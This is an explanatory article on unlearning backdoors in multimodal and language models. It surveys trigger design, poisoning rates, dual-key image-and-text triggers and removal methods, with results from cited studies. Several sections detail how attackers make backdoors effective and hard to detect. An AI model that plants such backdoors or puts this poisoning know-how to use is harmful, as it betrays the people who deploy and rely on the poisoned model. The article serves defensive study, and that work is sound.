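# Removing Backdoors from Models That Combine Text, Images and Sensor Data

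## What a backdoor is and what it means to unlearn one

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model produce an attacker's chosen output whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Attackers insert the rule by tampering with the training data, which the owner often can't see because many organisations download a model that somebody else trained or pay an outside firm to train one. Backdoor unlearning changes the trained model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) until the pattern loses its effect, without training the model again from scratch. Researchers developed most methods of this kind on networks that take a single kind of input, or modality, usually images or text. Multimodal models take several at once, so an attacker can put the pattern in a camera image, a sentence or a laser scan.

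### Two backdoors and the terms for them

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector for American traffic signs on a dataset to which they had added altered pictures of stop signs. Each altered sign had a yellow square on it, about the size of a Post-it note, and was labeled "speed limit". The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the altered pictures, and few buyers would reject a model over a gap that small. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

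The multimodal example comes from visual question answering, where a model receives a photograph and a question about it. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) trained models to answer normally unless the photograph has a small patch in the middle and the question starts with a particular word. In their illustration, the word is "consider" and the answer becomes "wallet", whatever the photograph shows. A trigger that has one part in each of two modalities and needs both is called a dual-key trigger, and a later section covers the design. After tampering with 1% of the training data, they got their best backdoors to work on over 98% of inputs that contained both parts.

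The yellow square is a trigger, the input pattern that activates a backdoor. "Speed limit" and "wallet" are target outputs. Poisoned data are the training examples from which the model learns to link the trigger to the target output, and they are usually a small share of the training set. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger more formally as a transformation π of the input x such that π(x) stays within a small distance of x and the model gives the target output on π(x) with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. This definition also covers triggers that are faint blends or warps of the whole picture rather than distinct objects.

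Two numbers describe a backdoored model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target output, so it estimates the 1 − ε in that definition. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger. For the yellow square, the ASR is 90.3% and clean accuracy is 89.3%. An owner who tests the model only on ordinary held-out examples measures clean accuracy and learns nothing about the backdoor. Walmer and colleagues exclude a question from the ASR if any of its ten human annotators gave the target output as an answer, because answering "wallet" for a picture of a wallet is not evidence that the attack worked.

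### The unlearning objective

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs lie from the wanted ones. Most unlearning methods do the same with a loss in two parts:

total loss(θ) = forgetting loss(θ; F) + λ × preservation loss(θ; P)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. F is the forget set, the examples that define the behaviour to remove; for a backdoor these are usually inputs that carry the trigger. P is the preservation set, the examples that keep wanted behaviour intact, which many papers call the retain set. λ sets how heavily damage to wanted behaviour counts relative to forgetting. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the general form for multimodal models. In its next formula, for vision-language models, λ multiplies the forgetting term instead, so a large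 λ there favours forgetting over preservation, the opposite of its effect in the general form.

*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) divides forgetting losses into untargeted and targeted. Untargeted forgetting only pushes the model away from its old output. The standard method is gradient ascent, which raises the loss that was minimised to teach the model the target output. That loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the target output. As p approaches zero, −log p grows without limit, so the optimiser can keep raising the loss and damaging the model long after the trigger has stopped working. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) lists this unbounded loss among the main weaknesses of the two-part objective.

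Gradient ascent has a second problem when it is used to remove backdoors, which *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) traces to the gradient. Each step of ascent lowers the model's score for the target class and raises the score of every other class k in proportion to p_k, the probability that class already has. Suppose that on a stop sign with the yellow square the model gives 0.90 to "speed limit", 0.08 to "warning" and 0.02 to "stop". The first step then raises the score for "warning" four times as much as the score for "stop", and the model may well end up classifying stop signs with yellow squares as warning signs. The ASR would fall to zero, because it counts only the original target output, but the square would still control the model's output. Chapagain and colleagues call this trigger shifting.

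Targeted forgetting avoids this problem by specifying what the model should do instead. One method leaves the trigger on the input and restores the true label, so a stop sign with a yellow square is again labelled as a stop sign. Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to produce the same output distribution with the trigger as without it. In both cases, the loss has a minimum that the optimiser can reach and stop at.

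The preservation loss is usually the ordinary training loss on clean examples with their correct answers. It is needed because the model uses the same weights for many things, so a change that weakens the response to a yellow square can also weaken the response to yellow signs. When no preservation set is available, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) sets λ to zero, which leaves nothing in the objective to protect the rest of the model. A poor preservation set can do nearly as much harm. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, points out that a repair can reduce the ASR to zero by destroying the target class, for example by making a sign reader never output "speed limit" again. Yu therefore reports clean accuracy on the target class separately.

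Whatever the value of λ, unlearning can miss part of the backdoor, because the forget set describes one trigger and other patterns may also activate the backdoor. Abad and colleagues took small image classifiers, applied existing defences until the original trigger did no better than chance, and then found other patterns that still produced the target output more than 90% of the time. Some of that success may reflect the ordinary fragility of image classifiers, since optimised noise can push an undefended classifier towards almost any label. Abad and colleagues answer that many of the patterns shift the model's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger did. That makes a shared mechanism plausible, so a low ASR for the known trigger is weaker evidence of removal than it looks.

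### Deletion, detection and filtering

The word "unlearning" came to this field from data deletion, where a person asks a company to remove their records and the company wants a model on which those records have no influence. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives the strict standard, which is that exact unlearning yields the model that the same training procedure would have produced from the remaining data alone. Backdoor unlearning instead aims, as Yu puts it, to break the link between trigger and target output. A defender who has reconstructed a trigger can therefore unlearn the backdoor without having any poisoned examples to delete. A company could also exactly unlearn half of the poisoned examples and still have a backdoored model, if the other half were enough to teach it the backdoor.

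A detector can show that a model probably contains a backdoor, and sometimes provides a guess at the target output, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Abad and colleagues describe defences for finished models as detection followed by repair, and the repair often starts from what the detector found.

Filtering happens later still, when the model is in use. A filter inspects each input and blocks or cleans the suspicious ones. One text filter, ONION, looks for words that make a sentence improbable under a language model. The backdoor stays in the weights, so it still works when someone runs the model without the filter. The literature doesn't always separate filtering from unlearning clearly. Yu's own method flags unusual inputs by their internal features and replaces those features with neutral ones, which brought the average ASR down to 7.1% across four image triggers. Yu calls this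 "update-free" unlearning, although it changes no weights, and counts it as an advantage that an operator can switch the edit off. If unlearning means changing the weights, this is a fairly effective run-time defence instead.

### What the defender knows

The difficulty of unlearning a backdoor depends mostly on how the defender gets a forget set. If the defender knows the trigger, perhaps because an auditor has found the poisoned examples, they can add it to clean inputs to make as many forget examples as they need. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 in their controlled experiments in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*. They also note that unlearning studies commonly assume the defender knows the trigger, so reports of near-perfect removal may depend on that assumption.

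A defender who doesn't know the trigger can estimate it by trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that forces the suspect model to one output, and then build the forget set from the result. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes the basic version, in which the defender stamps the recovered pattern onto clean inputs, keeps their true labels, and trains the model on them. Any error in the reconstruction carries over to the forget set, so the model may unlearn a pattern the attacker never used and keep some response to the real trigger.

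When the trigger is unknown, the defender has only some clean data and no triggered examples to apply the forgetting term to. The defender can then use only the preservation half of the objective, which means training further on clean examples and hoping the backdoor fades. *LoRA as Oracle* falls back on this when the search returns a pattern spread over the whole image, and reports that a short pass of clean training is enough for triggers of that sort. Abdelraheem and colleagues are less hopeful about clean training in general. They write that in large pre-trained models it frequently erases useful knowledge and struggles against more sophisticated attacks.

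### How multimodal models are built, and where a backdoor could sit

Nearly every multimodal model begins with encoders, usually one for each modality. An encoder turns data from one modality into vectors, which are lists of numbers that later layers can compare and combine. The model combines the encoders' outputs in a step called fusion. Designs differ mainly in how much processing happens before fusion.

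In late fusion, each modality passes through almost a whole network of its own. A camera branch and a LiDAR (a laser scanner that returns a cloud of distance points) branch might each produce a list of likely objects, which a small final stage averages or weighs. In early fusion, the model joins the inputs while they are still close to raw, for instance by attaching the camera's colours to the LiDAR points, and a single shared network processes the result. Many designs fall in between, and researchers do not all use the two terms in the same way.

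The distinction matters because a part of a model can only hold a rule about the inputs it receives. The image encoder can contain a whole backdoor if the trigger is entirely in the image. If the trigger requires both a patch and the word "consider", some of the backdoor must be at the fusion step or later, because the image encoder never receives the question. In the models of Walmer and colleagues, the image encoder was an object detector from a trusted source, which the attacker could not modify, so the backdoor had to be in the network that combined the detector's output with the question. By the same reasoning, an early-fusion model could carry either kind of backdoor almost anywhere in its shared layers, leaving a defender no clean branch to fall back on. This claim about early-fusion models is an inference from their structure, not an experimental result.

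Contrastive alignment links modalities without a joint network. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Training on pairs of images and captions moves the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors of a few candidate captions ("a photo of a stop sign") and picks the nearest caption. A backdoor in the image encoder moves the vector of any triggered picture close to the vector of the attacker's caption. Abdelraheem and colleagues kept CLIP's text encoder frozen and poisoned only the training of its image encoder. The resulting backdoors had ASRs between 91% and nearly 100% on three image datasets.

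Most of today's image-reading chatbots rely on projection into a language model's token space. A language model handles text as tokens, pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this design, a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called a projector converts those into vectors of the kind the language model uses for tokens, and the language model reads them in line with the words of the prompt and writes its answer. That leaves three sites for a backdoor. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark from Fudan University and two other universities, researchers trained different parts of such a model on poisoned data, with an image patch as the trigger, and measured the ASR each time:

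| Part that the researchers trained | Model refuses to answer | Model swaps one concept for another | Model describes the attacker's picture instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder only | 99.8% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model only | 99.6% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and projector | 99.3% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| Whole model | 99.9% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

A backdoor with a crude target output, such as a refusal, can sit in either the vision encoder or the language model. Backdoors that make the model describe a different picture worked much better in the vision encoder, while those that swap one concept for another worked better in the language model. These figures show which parts *can* carry a backdoor when the attacker trains only that part. They don't show where the backdoor sits in the bottom row, because training there could have spread it over the whole model.

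A backdoor in an encoder can also spread to other models that use the encoder. Developers reuse encoders freely, and LLaVA and similar models use CLIP's image encoders. Gu and colleagues tested an early version of this problem by keeping the feature-extracting layers of a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs and retraining the remaining layers on clean Swedish signs. The trigger, a square, cut the new model's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, but lowered the accuracy of a counterpart trained without the backdoor by only 2.5 points. Those were image networks from 2017, and it is again an inference that the result carries over to a chatbot with a reused encoder. But *BackdoorVLM* describes it as common practice to freeze the vision encoder and train only the projector and the language model. A defender who unlearns in that way leaves any backdoor in the encoder intact, and can at most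 train the later layers to ignore it.

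## How triggers are removed from single-modality networks

Methods for removing triggers from single-modality networks differ mostly in what the defender starts with. The defender may have a full set of triggered examples, or only a few hundred clean ones and no knowledge of what the trigger looks like.

### Gradient ascent, and why the trigger can move

Gradient ascent is the simplest method, and it needs triggered examples. It takes the forget set F, with the attacker's labels still on it, and moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss:

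θ ← θ + η × gradient of loss(θ; F)

Here η is the step size. Defenders usually add ordinary training on clean examples, so the optimiser minimises the clean loss minus the triggered loss. This difference has no lower bound.

Ascent can also cause trigger shifting, which *Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly for two labels. Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and a backdoor makes it label negative reviews positive when they contain the trigger. Any probability that ascent takes away from "positive" must go to "negative", so ascent on one label is equivalent to ordinary training towards the other. "Negative" is the correct label for the forget set, because the attacker put the trigger on negative reviews. But every example in the set contains the trigger, so the model can learn that any review with the trigger is negative,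 and then misclassify positive reviews that contain it. Zhao and colleagues argue that with more than two labels, the trigger will tend to become associated with one of the others, because the optimiser follows the steepest direction.

The ASR misses such a shift, so Zhao and colleagues add the trigger to test inputs from every class, keep the true labels, and compare the model's accuracy with that of a model retrained without the poison. Chapagain and colleagues use the same measure. They tested NPO (negative preference optimization), a gentler method related to gradient ascent that treats the triggered output as an answer to avoid, on a LLaMA-2 model whose trigger was an unusual sentence structure. After NPO, the model classified only 6.0% of triggered negative reviews as positive, but its accuracy over all triggered reviews was 66.9%, compared with 79.0% for the retrained model. The test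 set has about as many positive reviews as negative ones, so these averages imply that the model classified roughly 60% of positive reviews as negative when the trigger was present. The standard deviation of accuracy over three training runs was about 14 points, so the shift was probably severe in some runs and mild in others.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, Robust Gradient Ascent, weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds and penalises excessive drift in the weights, though the method is still a form of untargeted forgetting.

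### Reconstructing the trigger first

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is meant for a defender who has no triggered examples. For each label c, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that together turn clean pictures into c. *LoRA as Oracle* uses a search of the same form once it has settled on a suspect label:

minimise over m and p: average of loss(f(x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m), c) + λ‖m‖₁

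The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the picture where the mask is 1, and the picture stays unchanged where the mask is 0. The last term adds up the mask values, so λ sets the penalty for covering more of the picture.

For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest part of an image, called a mask, that it can change to make the classifier give that label. Changing enough of the picture can force almost any label. But if a traffic-sign classifier has a backdoor for "speed limit", a small square is enough to make it give every sign that label, while the search has to redraw most of the sign to get "warning". Neural Cleanse flags any label whose mask is far smaller than the others as suspicious.

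The defender then trains on a mix of unstamped pictures and stamped pictures with their true labels. If the stamped pictures come from every class, the trigger no longer predicts any label, so the model doesn't learn to link it to a new one. A defender who stamped only stop signs might teach the model that a yellow square means "stop". This inference from the two-label argument suggests that the forget set should have a mix of classes as well as correct labels.

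The search for a trigger has to run once per label, so it takes a lot of compute when there are many labels. It also depends on the trigger being compact. *LoRA as Oracle* repeats the search from several random starting points and keeps the smallest mask, but if the trigger covers the whole input, there is no patch to find.

### Alternating between attack and repair

I-BAU, short for adversarial unlearning of backdoors via implicit hypergradient, does not try to identify the target label at all. It solves a minimax problem, in which one optimisation sits inside another:

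minimise over θ, maximise over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C: average of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y)

The inner step keeps the weights fixed and looks for the single perturbation δ, no larger than C, that does the most harm when added to every clean image. The outer step trains the weights to give the correct labels y despite δ. The inner step then runs again on the updated model. In a backdoored network, the trigger is an unusually harmful perturbation, so the inner step should find something like it early on. The "implicit hypergradient" corrects the outer step for how the worst δ changes with the weights.

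I-BAU did poorly when Min, Pham and Sun (2024) tested it against 12 kinds of backdoor in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*. They gave each defence 1% of the clean training data, which is 500 pictures for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). I-BAU lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 98% to 50% and reduced clean accuracy by 10 points. It completely removed one backdoor, whose trigger is a faint wave pattern, but another with a smooth low-frequency trigger kept an ASR of 88%. Min and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method with very little data, so these figures are better evidence of how I-BAU performs when clean examples are scarce than of its best performance.

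### Unlearning clean data to expose the backdoor

Min and colleagues' own method, ULRL (unlearn and relearn), uses gradient ascent on clean pictures to find neurons that may be involved in the backdoor. The defender raises the loss until accuracy on these pictures drops below 20%, then measures how far the weights of each neuron in the last layer have moved. This layer has one neuron per class, so a ten-class network has ten to check. Neurons with unusually large changes are treated as suspects, and the damaged model is discarded. Min and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that these changes occur because strengthening the backdoor is an easy way to raise the loss, since it pulls clean pictures towards the target label.

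The defender next restores the original weights, resets the suspect neurons to random values, and trains the whole network on the clean examples with an extra term:

clean loss + α × sum over suspects of cos(wᵢ, wᵢ original)

The cosine is 1 when a neuron's new weights point in the same direction as the old ones and −1 when they point in the opposite direction, so minimising it pushes the neuron away from its backdoored state. In the worked example, the trigger was a faint picture blended into the whole image, and the target was class 0. The method flagged neurons 0 and 6, with scores of 23.2 and 12.4 against a threshold of 3.5. Neuron 6 stands for frogs, which had no part in the attack, so flagging it looks like a false alarm. Resetting the two neurons changed only 1,026 parameters. After eight passes over the clean data, the ASR fell from 99.9% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy was about 90%.

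Across the 12 backdoors on CIFAR-10, ULRL reduced the average ASR to just over 1%, with a worst case of 11.6%. It was less effective against a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier, where the ASR remained at 22.8%. These are strong results for a method that uses only 1% of the data. But Min and colleagues used different learning rates and values of α for different datasets, and a defender with no triggered examples couldn't measure ASR to choose these settings.

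### Training the model to ignore the trigger

TICU (trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning) is the targeted method from Chapagain and colleagues, which trains the model to treat a text alike with and without the trigger. The loss has four parts:

clean loss + λ₁[KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] + λ₂[1 − cos(h, h′)] + λ₃‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here p and q are the model's label probabilities without and with the trigger, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The third part likewise compares the model's internal vectors, h and h′. The fourth keeps the weights near their starting values θ₀. The clean loss is needed because, without it, the model could satisfy the second part by giving the attacker's answer on clean text too.

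When p and q are close, the trigger can do little to favour any label. If KL(p‖q) is at most ε, then by Pinsker's inequality the trigger can move at most √(ε/2) of the probability between labels. A divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a shift of at most 10 percentage points. Chapagain and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee removal, because training lowers the divergence only for the triggers it samples.

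Tests of TICU covered 45 settings, which combined five language models, three text-classification datasets and three kinds of trigger (rare words, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure). In 30 of them, TICU's triggered accuracy was closer to the retrained model's than the strongest competitor's. In one LLaMA-2 setting, TICU was 0.4 points away from the retrained model, while NPO was 12.1 points away. Many of TICU's other wins were by less than a point, over three runs.

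TICU looks worse if you count only the triggered inputs that still go to the attacker's label. By that measure, it beat the strongest competitor in 17 of the 45 settings. After TICU was applied to a news classifier built on Mistral, the sentence-structure trigger still sent 69% of inputs from other classes to the attacker's label, and accuracy on triggered inputs was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% for retraining. Robust Gradient Ascent did about as badly there. Chapagain and colleagues report only the strongest competitor in each setting, which is never plain gradient ascent, so their table doesn't show how often plain ascent shifts a trigger.

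In tests that removed one part of the loss at a time, dropping the fourth part did the most damage, raising the flip rate from 9% to 41% in one setting. This is surprising because the fourth part holds the weights close to those of the backdoored model. Chapagain and colleagues credit this part with keeping the unlearning stable.

TICU can only be used if the trigger to insert is known or can be estimated. In these experiments, the researchers used clustering to find likely poisoned examples, then estimated the trigger from words, phrases or structures that were unusually common among them. They didn't measure how accurate the clustering was, so it's hard to tell whether the failures came from the unlearning or from a bad estimate of the trigger.

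### Does unlearning remove poison at all?

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested seven unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, further training on the remaining data, and retraining only the last layers. They gave each method every poisoned example as the forget set, which is more than most defenders will have. No method undid all the kinds of poisoning tested, in image classifiers or language models, and which methods worked depended on the task. They concluded that the methods offered little benefit over retraining.

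The June 2024 version of the paper explicitly excludes backdoors. One of its attacks lowers overall accuracy, another makes the model misclassify one specific input, and a third adds random noise to training examples to check whether the model still shows traces of it. None of these attacks has a trigger that a defender could add to new, correctly labelled inputs. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust unlearning as a way to delete data, but weaker evidence about backdoor removal.

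Abdelraheem and colleagues nevertheless present their findings as contradicting it. They found that plain gradient ascent on genuine triggered examples could remove backdoors from CLIP, even one from BadCLIP, an attack built to resist removal. But ascent was unstable, and continued training made it worse. When they had to reconstruct the trigger, ascent often removed a substantial share of clean accuracy along with the backdoor. Although they were promoting an alternative that subtracts a trigger's direction from the weights, the instability they reported fits what others have found.

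*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure of gradient ascent to statistical dependence between the forget set and the data to be kept, and reports that even simple correlations can cause it. The paper is about unlearning in general, but backdoor forget sets probably have this problem in a severe form, because a stop sign with a yellow square differs from an ordinary stop sign only by the square.

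If a defender finds only some of the poisoned examples, retraining on the rest of the data teaches the model the backdoor again from the ones they missed. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) address this problem by modifying SSD, an earlier technique that weakens the weights most important to the examples to be forgotten. Their version is less sensitive to outliers. They report that it removes backdoors better than SSD and reduces accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for SSD.

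### Removing one backdoor and weakening others

The methods above deal with one trigger at a time. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (June 2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested whether removing a known backdoor also weakens unknown ones. They gave six language models from the Qwen3, LLaMA 3 and Gaperon families eight backdoors each, with a different three-word trigger for each backdoor. Two of the backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative in tone, two forced a fixed sentence, and two forced upper or lower case. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training on ordinary web text in which 1% of the passages contained the trigger and continued normally after it. A control model got the same training without any triggers.

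The control kept its backdoors, so clean training alone does not explain the following results. In the LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors barely affected the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to weaken indirectly. Their average attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 100% after other kinds of backdoor were removed, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. In the Gaperon models, the French and German backdoors dated from the original training and the other six came later. In the larger of these models, removing either language backdoor removed the other and weakened the lower-case one.

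Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing changes inside the models. For each removal, they measured how much each component's output on triggered text changed, then added up the differences between these changes and those from removing the backdoor directly. The smaller the total, the lower the remaining ASR, with a rank correlation of about 0.93 in the larger LLaMA model and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The ASR usually stayed high until the total fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. This measure describes the transfer well, but a defender can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor because it requires text containing the trigger.

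Bouger and colleagues propose a kind of vaccination, in which a defender plants backdoors and then removes them in the hope of also removing an attacker's backdoor. The main doubt, which they raise themselves, is whether the models learned something as narrow as "ignore three odd words in the middle of a text". When they replaced one trigger with a row of emoji, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, while removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. This test covered only one pair of backdoors, and transfer between them was weak to begin with.

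The removals did little harm to general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the larger LLaMA model scored 62.6 with the backdoors and between 62.1 and 62.7 after the removals. The smaller Qwen3 model's MMLU score fell from 60.3 to 54.0 during the training that planted the backdoors, which contradicts the paper's claim that all its models stayed within half a point of the originals.

### What these methods assume

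The table lists the assumptions each method depends on. Some entries come from the method's formula rather than from a test in which the assumption failed.

| Method | Whole trigger in one input | Small or simple trigger | Fixed list of labels | Clean data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No, if the examples carry the full trigger | No | No | To limit damage |
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | Yes | Yes, one search per label | Yes |
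| I-BAU | Yes | Yes, no larger than C | No search over labels, but needs correct ones | Yes |
| ULRL | No search of the input | Backdoor in few neurons | Yes, one neuron per label | Yes, about 1% |
| TICU | Yes | Must be recoverable from examples | Yes, as tested | Yes |
| Removal by Bouger and colleagues | Yes | Must be known | No | Yes, ordinary text |

The first column matters most for a multimodal model. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both search only the set of possible pictures, but the dual-key trigger needs both a patch and the word "consider". If the defender searches over pictures while the questions stay ordinary, the patch does nothing, so the mask for "wallet" should be about as large as any other label's and the model would pass as clean. A defender would have to search both inputs jointly. TICU and the method of Bouger and colleagues could in principle insert both parts at once,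 but only if the defender already knows that there are two.

Gradient ascent avoids this problem when the defender has real poisoned examples, because those contain every part of the trigger. ULRL might avoid it too, because it does not search the input for a trigger. These studies did not test either method on a divided trigger.

Removal methods that assume a small, simple trigger can fail even with one modality. I-BAU adds the same perturbation δ to every picture, but a warp moves each picture's pixels, so no single δ can reproduce it. Min and colleagues found that one such backdoor still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 54% after I-BAU. A pattern of LiDAR points is even harder to express as a mask, because a scan has no fixed grid of pixels.

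A chatbot that describes pictures has no list of labels, so Neural Cleanse would have nothing to loop over. The last layer, which ULRL works on, would have a neuron for each of tens of thousands of tokens, most of which carry little information about the answer as a whole. Gradient ascent and Bouger and colleagues' method are easier to apply because they need only a loss on the output text.

Every method in the table except bare gradient ascent needs clean data, on the order of five hundred labelled photographs. This requirement is easy to overlook because photographs are easy to collect. For a model that fuses a camera with LiDAR, the defender needs pictures and scans of the same scene taken at the same moment. A defender who has only the pictures can at best repair the camera branch.

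## How a trigger can be spread across modalities

An attacker who poisons a multimodal model can put the whole trigger in one modality or split it across several, and can decide whether one part is enough to activate the backdoor. These choices determine which inputs produce the attacker's target output, and therefore which inputs a defender needs in the forget set.

### Four arrangements

A model that answers questions about photographs might have a backdoor that makes it answer "wallet". The simplest backdoor uses only one modality. It activates when the photograph contains a certain patch, regardless of the question, or when the question contains a certain word, regardless of the photograph. An either-part backdoor activates on the patch or the word, and either one is enough. A dual-key backdoor activates only when both are present.

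In the fourth arrangement, an attacker plants the rule W by poisoning text alone, and somebody later finds picture patterns that have the same effect as the word, although no training picture contained them. The model then follows W OR P′, where P′ means that the photograph contains one of these patterns. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in several families of image-reading chatbots.

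| Patch or pattern in photograph | Word in question | One modality: P | Either part: P OR W | All parts: P AND W | Planted through text, activated through pictures: W OR P′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | usual answer | usual answer | usual answer | usual answer |
| Yes | No | "wallet" | "wallet" | usual answer | "wallet" |
| No | Yes | usual answer | "wallet" | usual answer | "wallet" |
| Yes | Yes | "wallet" | "wallet" | "wallet" | "wallet" |

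The last column has the same entries as the either-part column, but the training data would differ. An auditor could find the patch of an either-part backdoor among the training pictures, but if the attacker poisoned only text, all of those pictures are clean.

A defender can disable a dual-key backdoor by removing the model's response to either part, but must remove both responses to disable an either-part backdoor. The dual-key backdoor is harder to find, however, because it produces no wrong answers until both parts are present, while a defender can find the parts of an either-part backdoor one at a time. The closest example to an either-part backdoor that Walmer and colleagues mention is earlier work on networks with several independent backdoors, each with its own trigger. Unlearning one of those might weaken another, as Bouger and colleagues found with text backdoors, but the effect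 was inconsistent in their experiments.

Real models follow these rules only approximately, so researchers measure the attack success rate (ASR) separately for inputs with both parts of the trigger and inputs with just one part (a partial trigger). A perfect dual-key backdoor has an ASR of 100% with both parts and 0% with either alone. If the ASR is near 100% both with the full trigger and with the word alone, the model has learned a text backdoor, even if the attacker intended a dual-key one.

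### The dual-key experiment

Walmer and colleagues say the main attraction of a dual-key backdoor is that users are unlikely to set it off by accident. If one ordinary photograph in a thousand resembled the trigger patch and one question in a thousand contained the trigger word, only about one input in a million would contain both, provided the two were unrelated.

"Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering" describes an attack that makes a model answer "wallet" when the image contains a certain patch and the question contains a certain word. The attack poisons 1% of the training data and divides the poisoned examples into three equal groups. In a training set of 30,000 examples, 100 would have both the patch and the word, with the answer changed to "wallet", 100 would have only the patch, and 100 would have only the word. The last two groups keep their correct answers,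 so the model learns to respond only when both parts are present.

The training data includes examples with only one part of the trigger because examples with both parts or neither fit four different rules. The model could learn to answer "wallet" when the word is present, when the patch is present, when either is present, or only when both are. A question that contains the word, paired with a photograph without the patch and the correct answer, rules out the first and third rules. A photograph with the patch, paired with a question without the word and the correct answer, rules out the second. Only the rule that requires both parts fits all the training data.

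To see whether this mattered in practice, Walmer and colleagues repeated the training without the one-part examples, so that the whole 1% carried both parts. They used a plain magenta square and, separately, their best patch, which they had tuned to trigger a strong response in the object detector at the front of the model. Each figure is an average over eight models.

| Patch | One-part examples in training | Both parts | Patch only | Word only |
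|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magenta square | Yes | 78.5% | 0.05% | 22.7% |
| Magenta square | No | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Best tuned patch | Yes | 98.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Best tuned patch | No | 99.99% | 0.02% | 98.2% |

Without the one-part examples, the models learned a text backdoor, and the patch had almost no effect. Testing only the full trigger would not have revealed this, and these backdoors would have scored slightly better than the real dual-key ones.

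With the one-part examples, the attack's success depended on the patch. Walmer and colleagues tried five solid colours, five tuned patches and five crops from photographs of real objects. With both parts present, the solid patches reached an average ASR of at most 80.1%, and the word alone activated those backdoors on almost 30% of questions. The tuned patches all reached at least 89%, with no more than 11% for the word alone. The crops did poorly, often worse than the solid patches. For any of the 15 patches, the patch alone activated the backdoor on under 0.3% of questions.

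The best tuned patch also needed very little poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it still had an ASR of 91.1% with both parts of the trigger and 1.3% with the word alone. The magenta square's ASR fell to 66.7% with both parts and was 45.1% with the word alone. At the 1% rate, accuracy on ordinary questions was nearly the same for models with the best tuned patch (60.7%) and clean models (60.75%).

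### Why the word is easier to learn

A trigger word always reaches the model as the same token, but a trigger patch must first pass through an object detector that wasn't trained to notice it. The only visual information the rest of the model receives is the detector's features for 36 regions of the picture, so it can't learn from the patch if none of those regions captures it. Solid squares often produced no new detections or inconsistent ones. The detector sometimes labelled a blue square as a blue sign and a magenta one as a lit screen.

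Walmer and colleagues tested backdoors with only one part, which allows a rough comparison of the triggers. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% for the word alone, 97.3% for the best tuned patch, and 61.2% for the magenta square.

Poor visibility can't be the whole explanation, though. The tuned patch worked well when it was the only trigger, yet it had almost no effect on models trained on both parts without one-part examples. The likely reason, inferred from these results, is that once a model has learned to answer "wallet" whenever the word appears, its loss on the poisoned examples is already close to zero, and learning the patch too would reduce it very little.

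*BackdoorVLM* found the same preference in newer models. The benchmark includes four attacks with one part in the picture and one in the text, among them a version of the design by Walmer and colleagues adapted to chatbots. Its researchers trained the language model and projector of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL on data with a poisoning rate of about 1%. They then repeated the training with one-part examples that kept their normal responses. These are the results for the adapted dual-key attack, where the target output is a description of the attacker's picture:

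| Model | One-part examples in training | Both parts | Picture part only | Text part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | No | 98.4% | 8.8% | 97.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | 55.5% | 1.8% | 43.4% |
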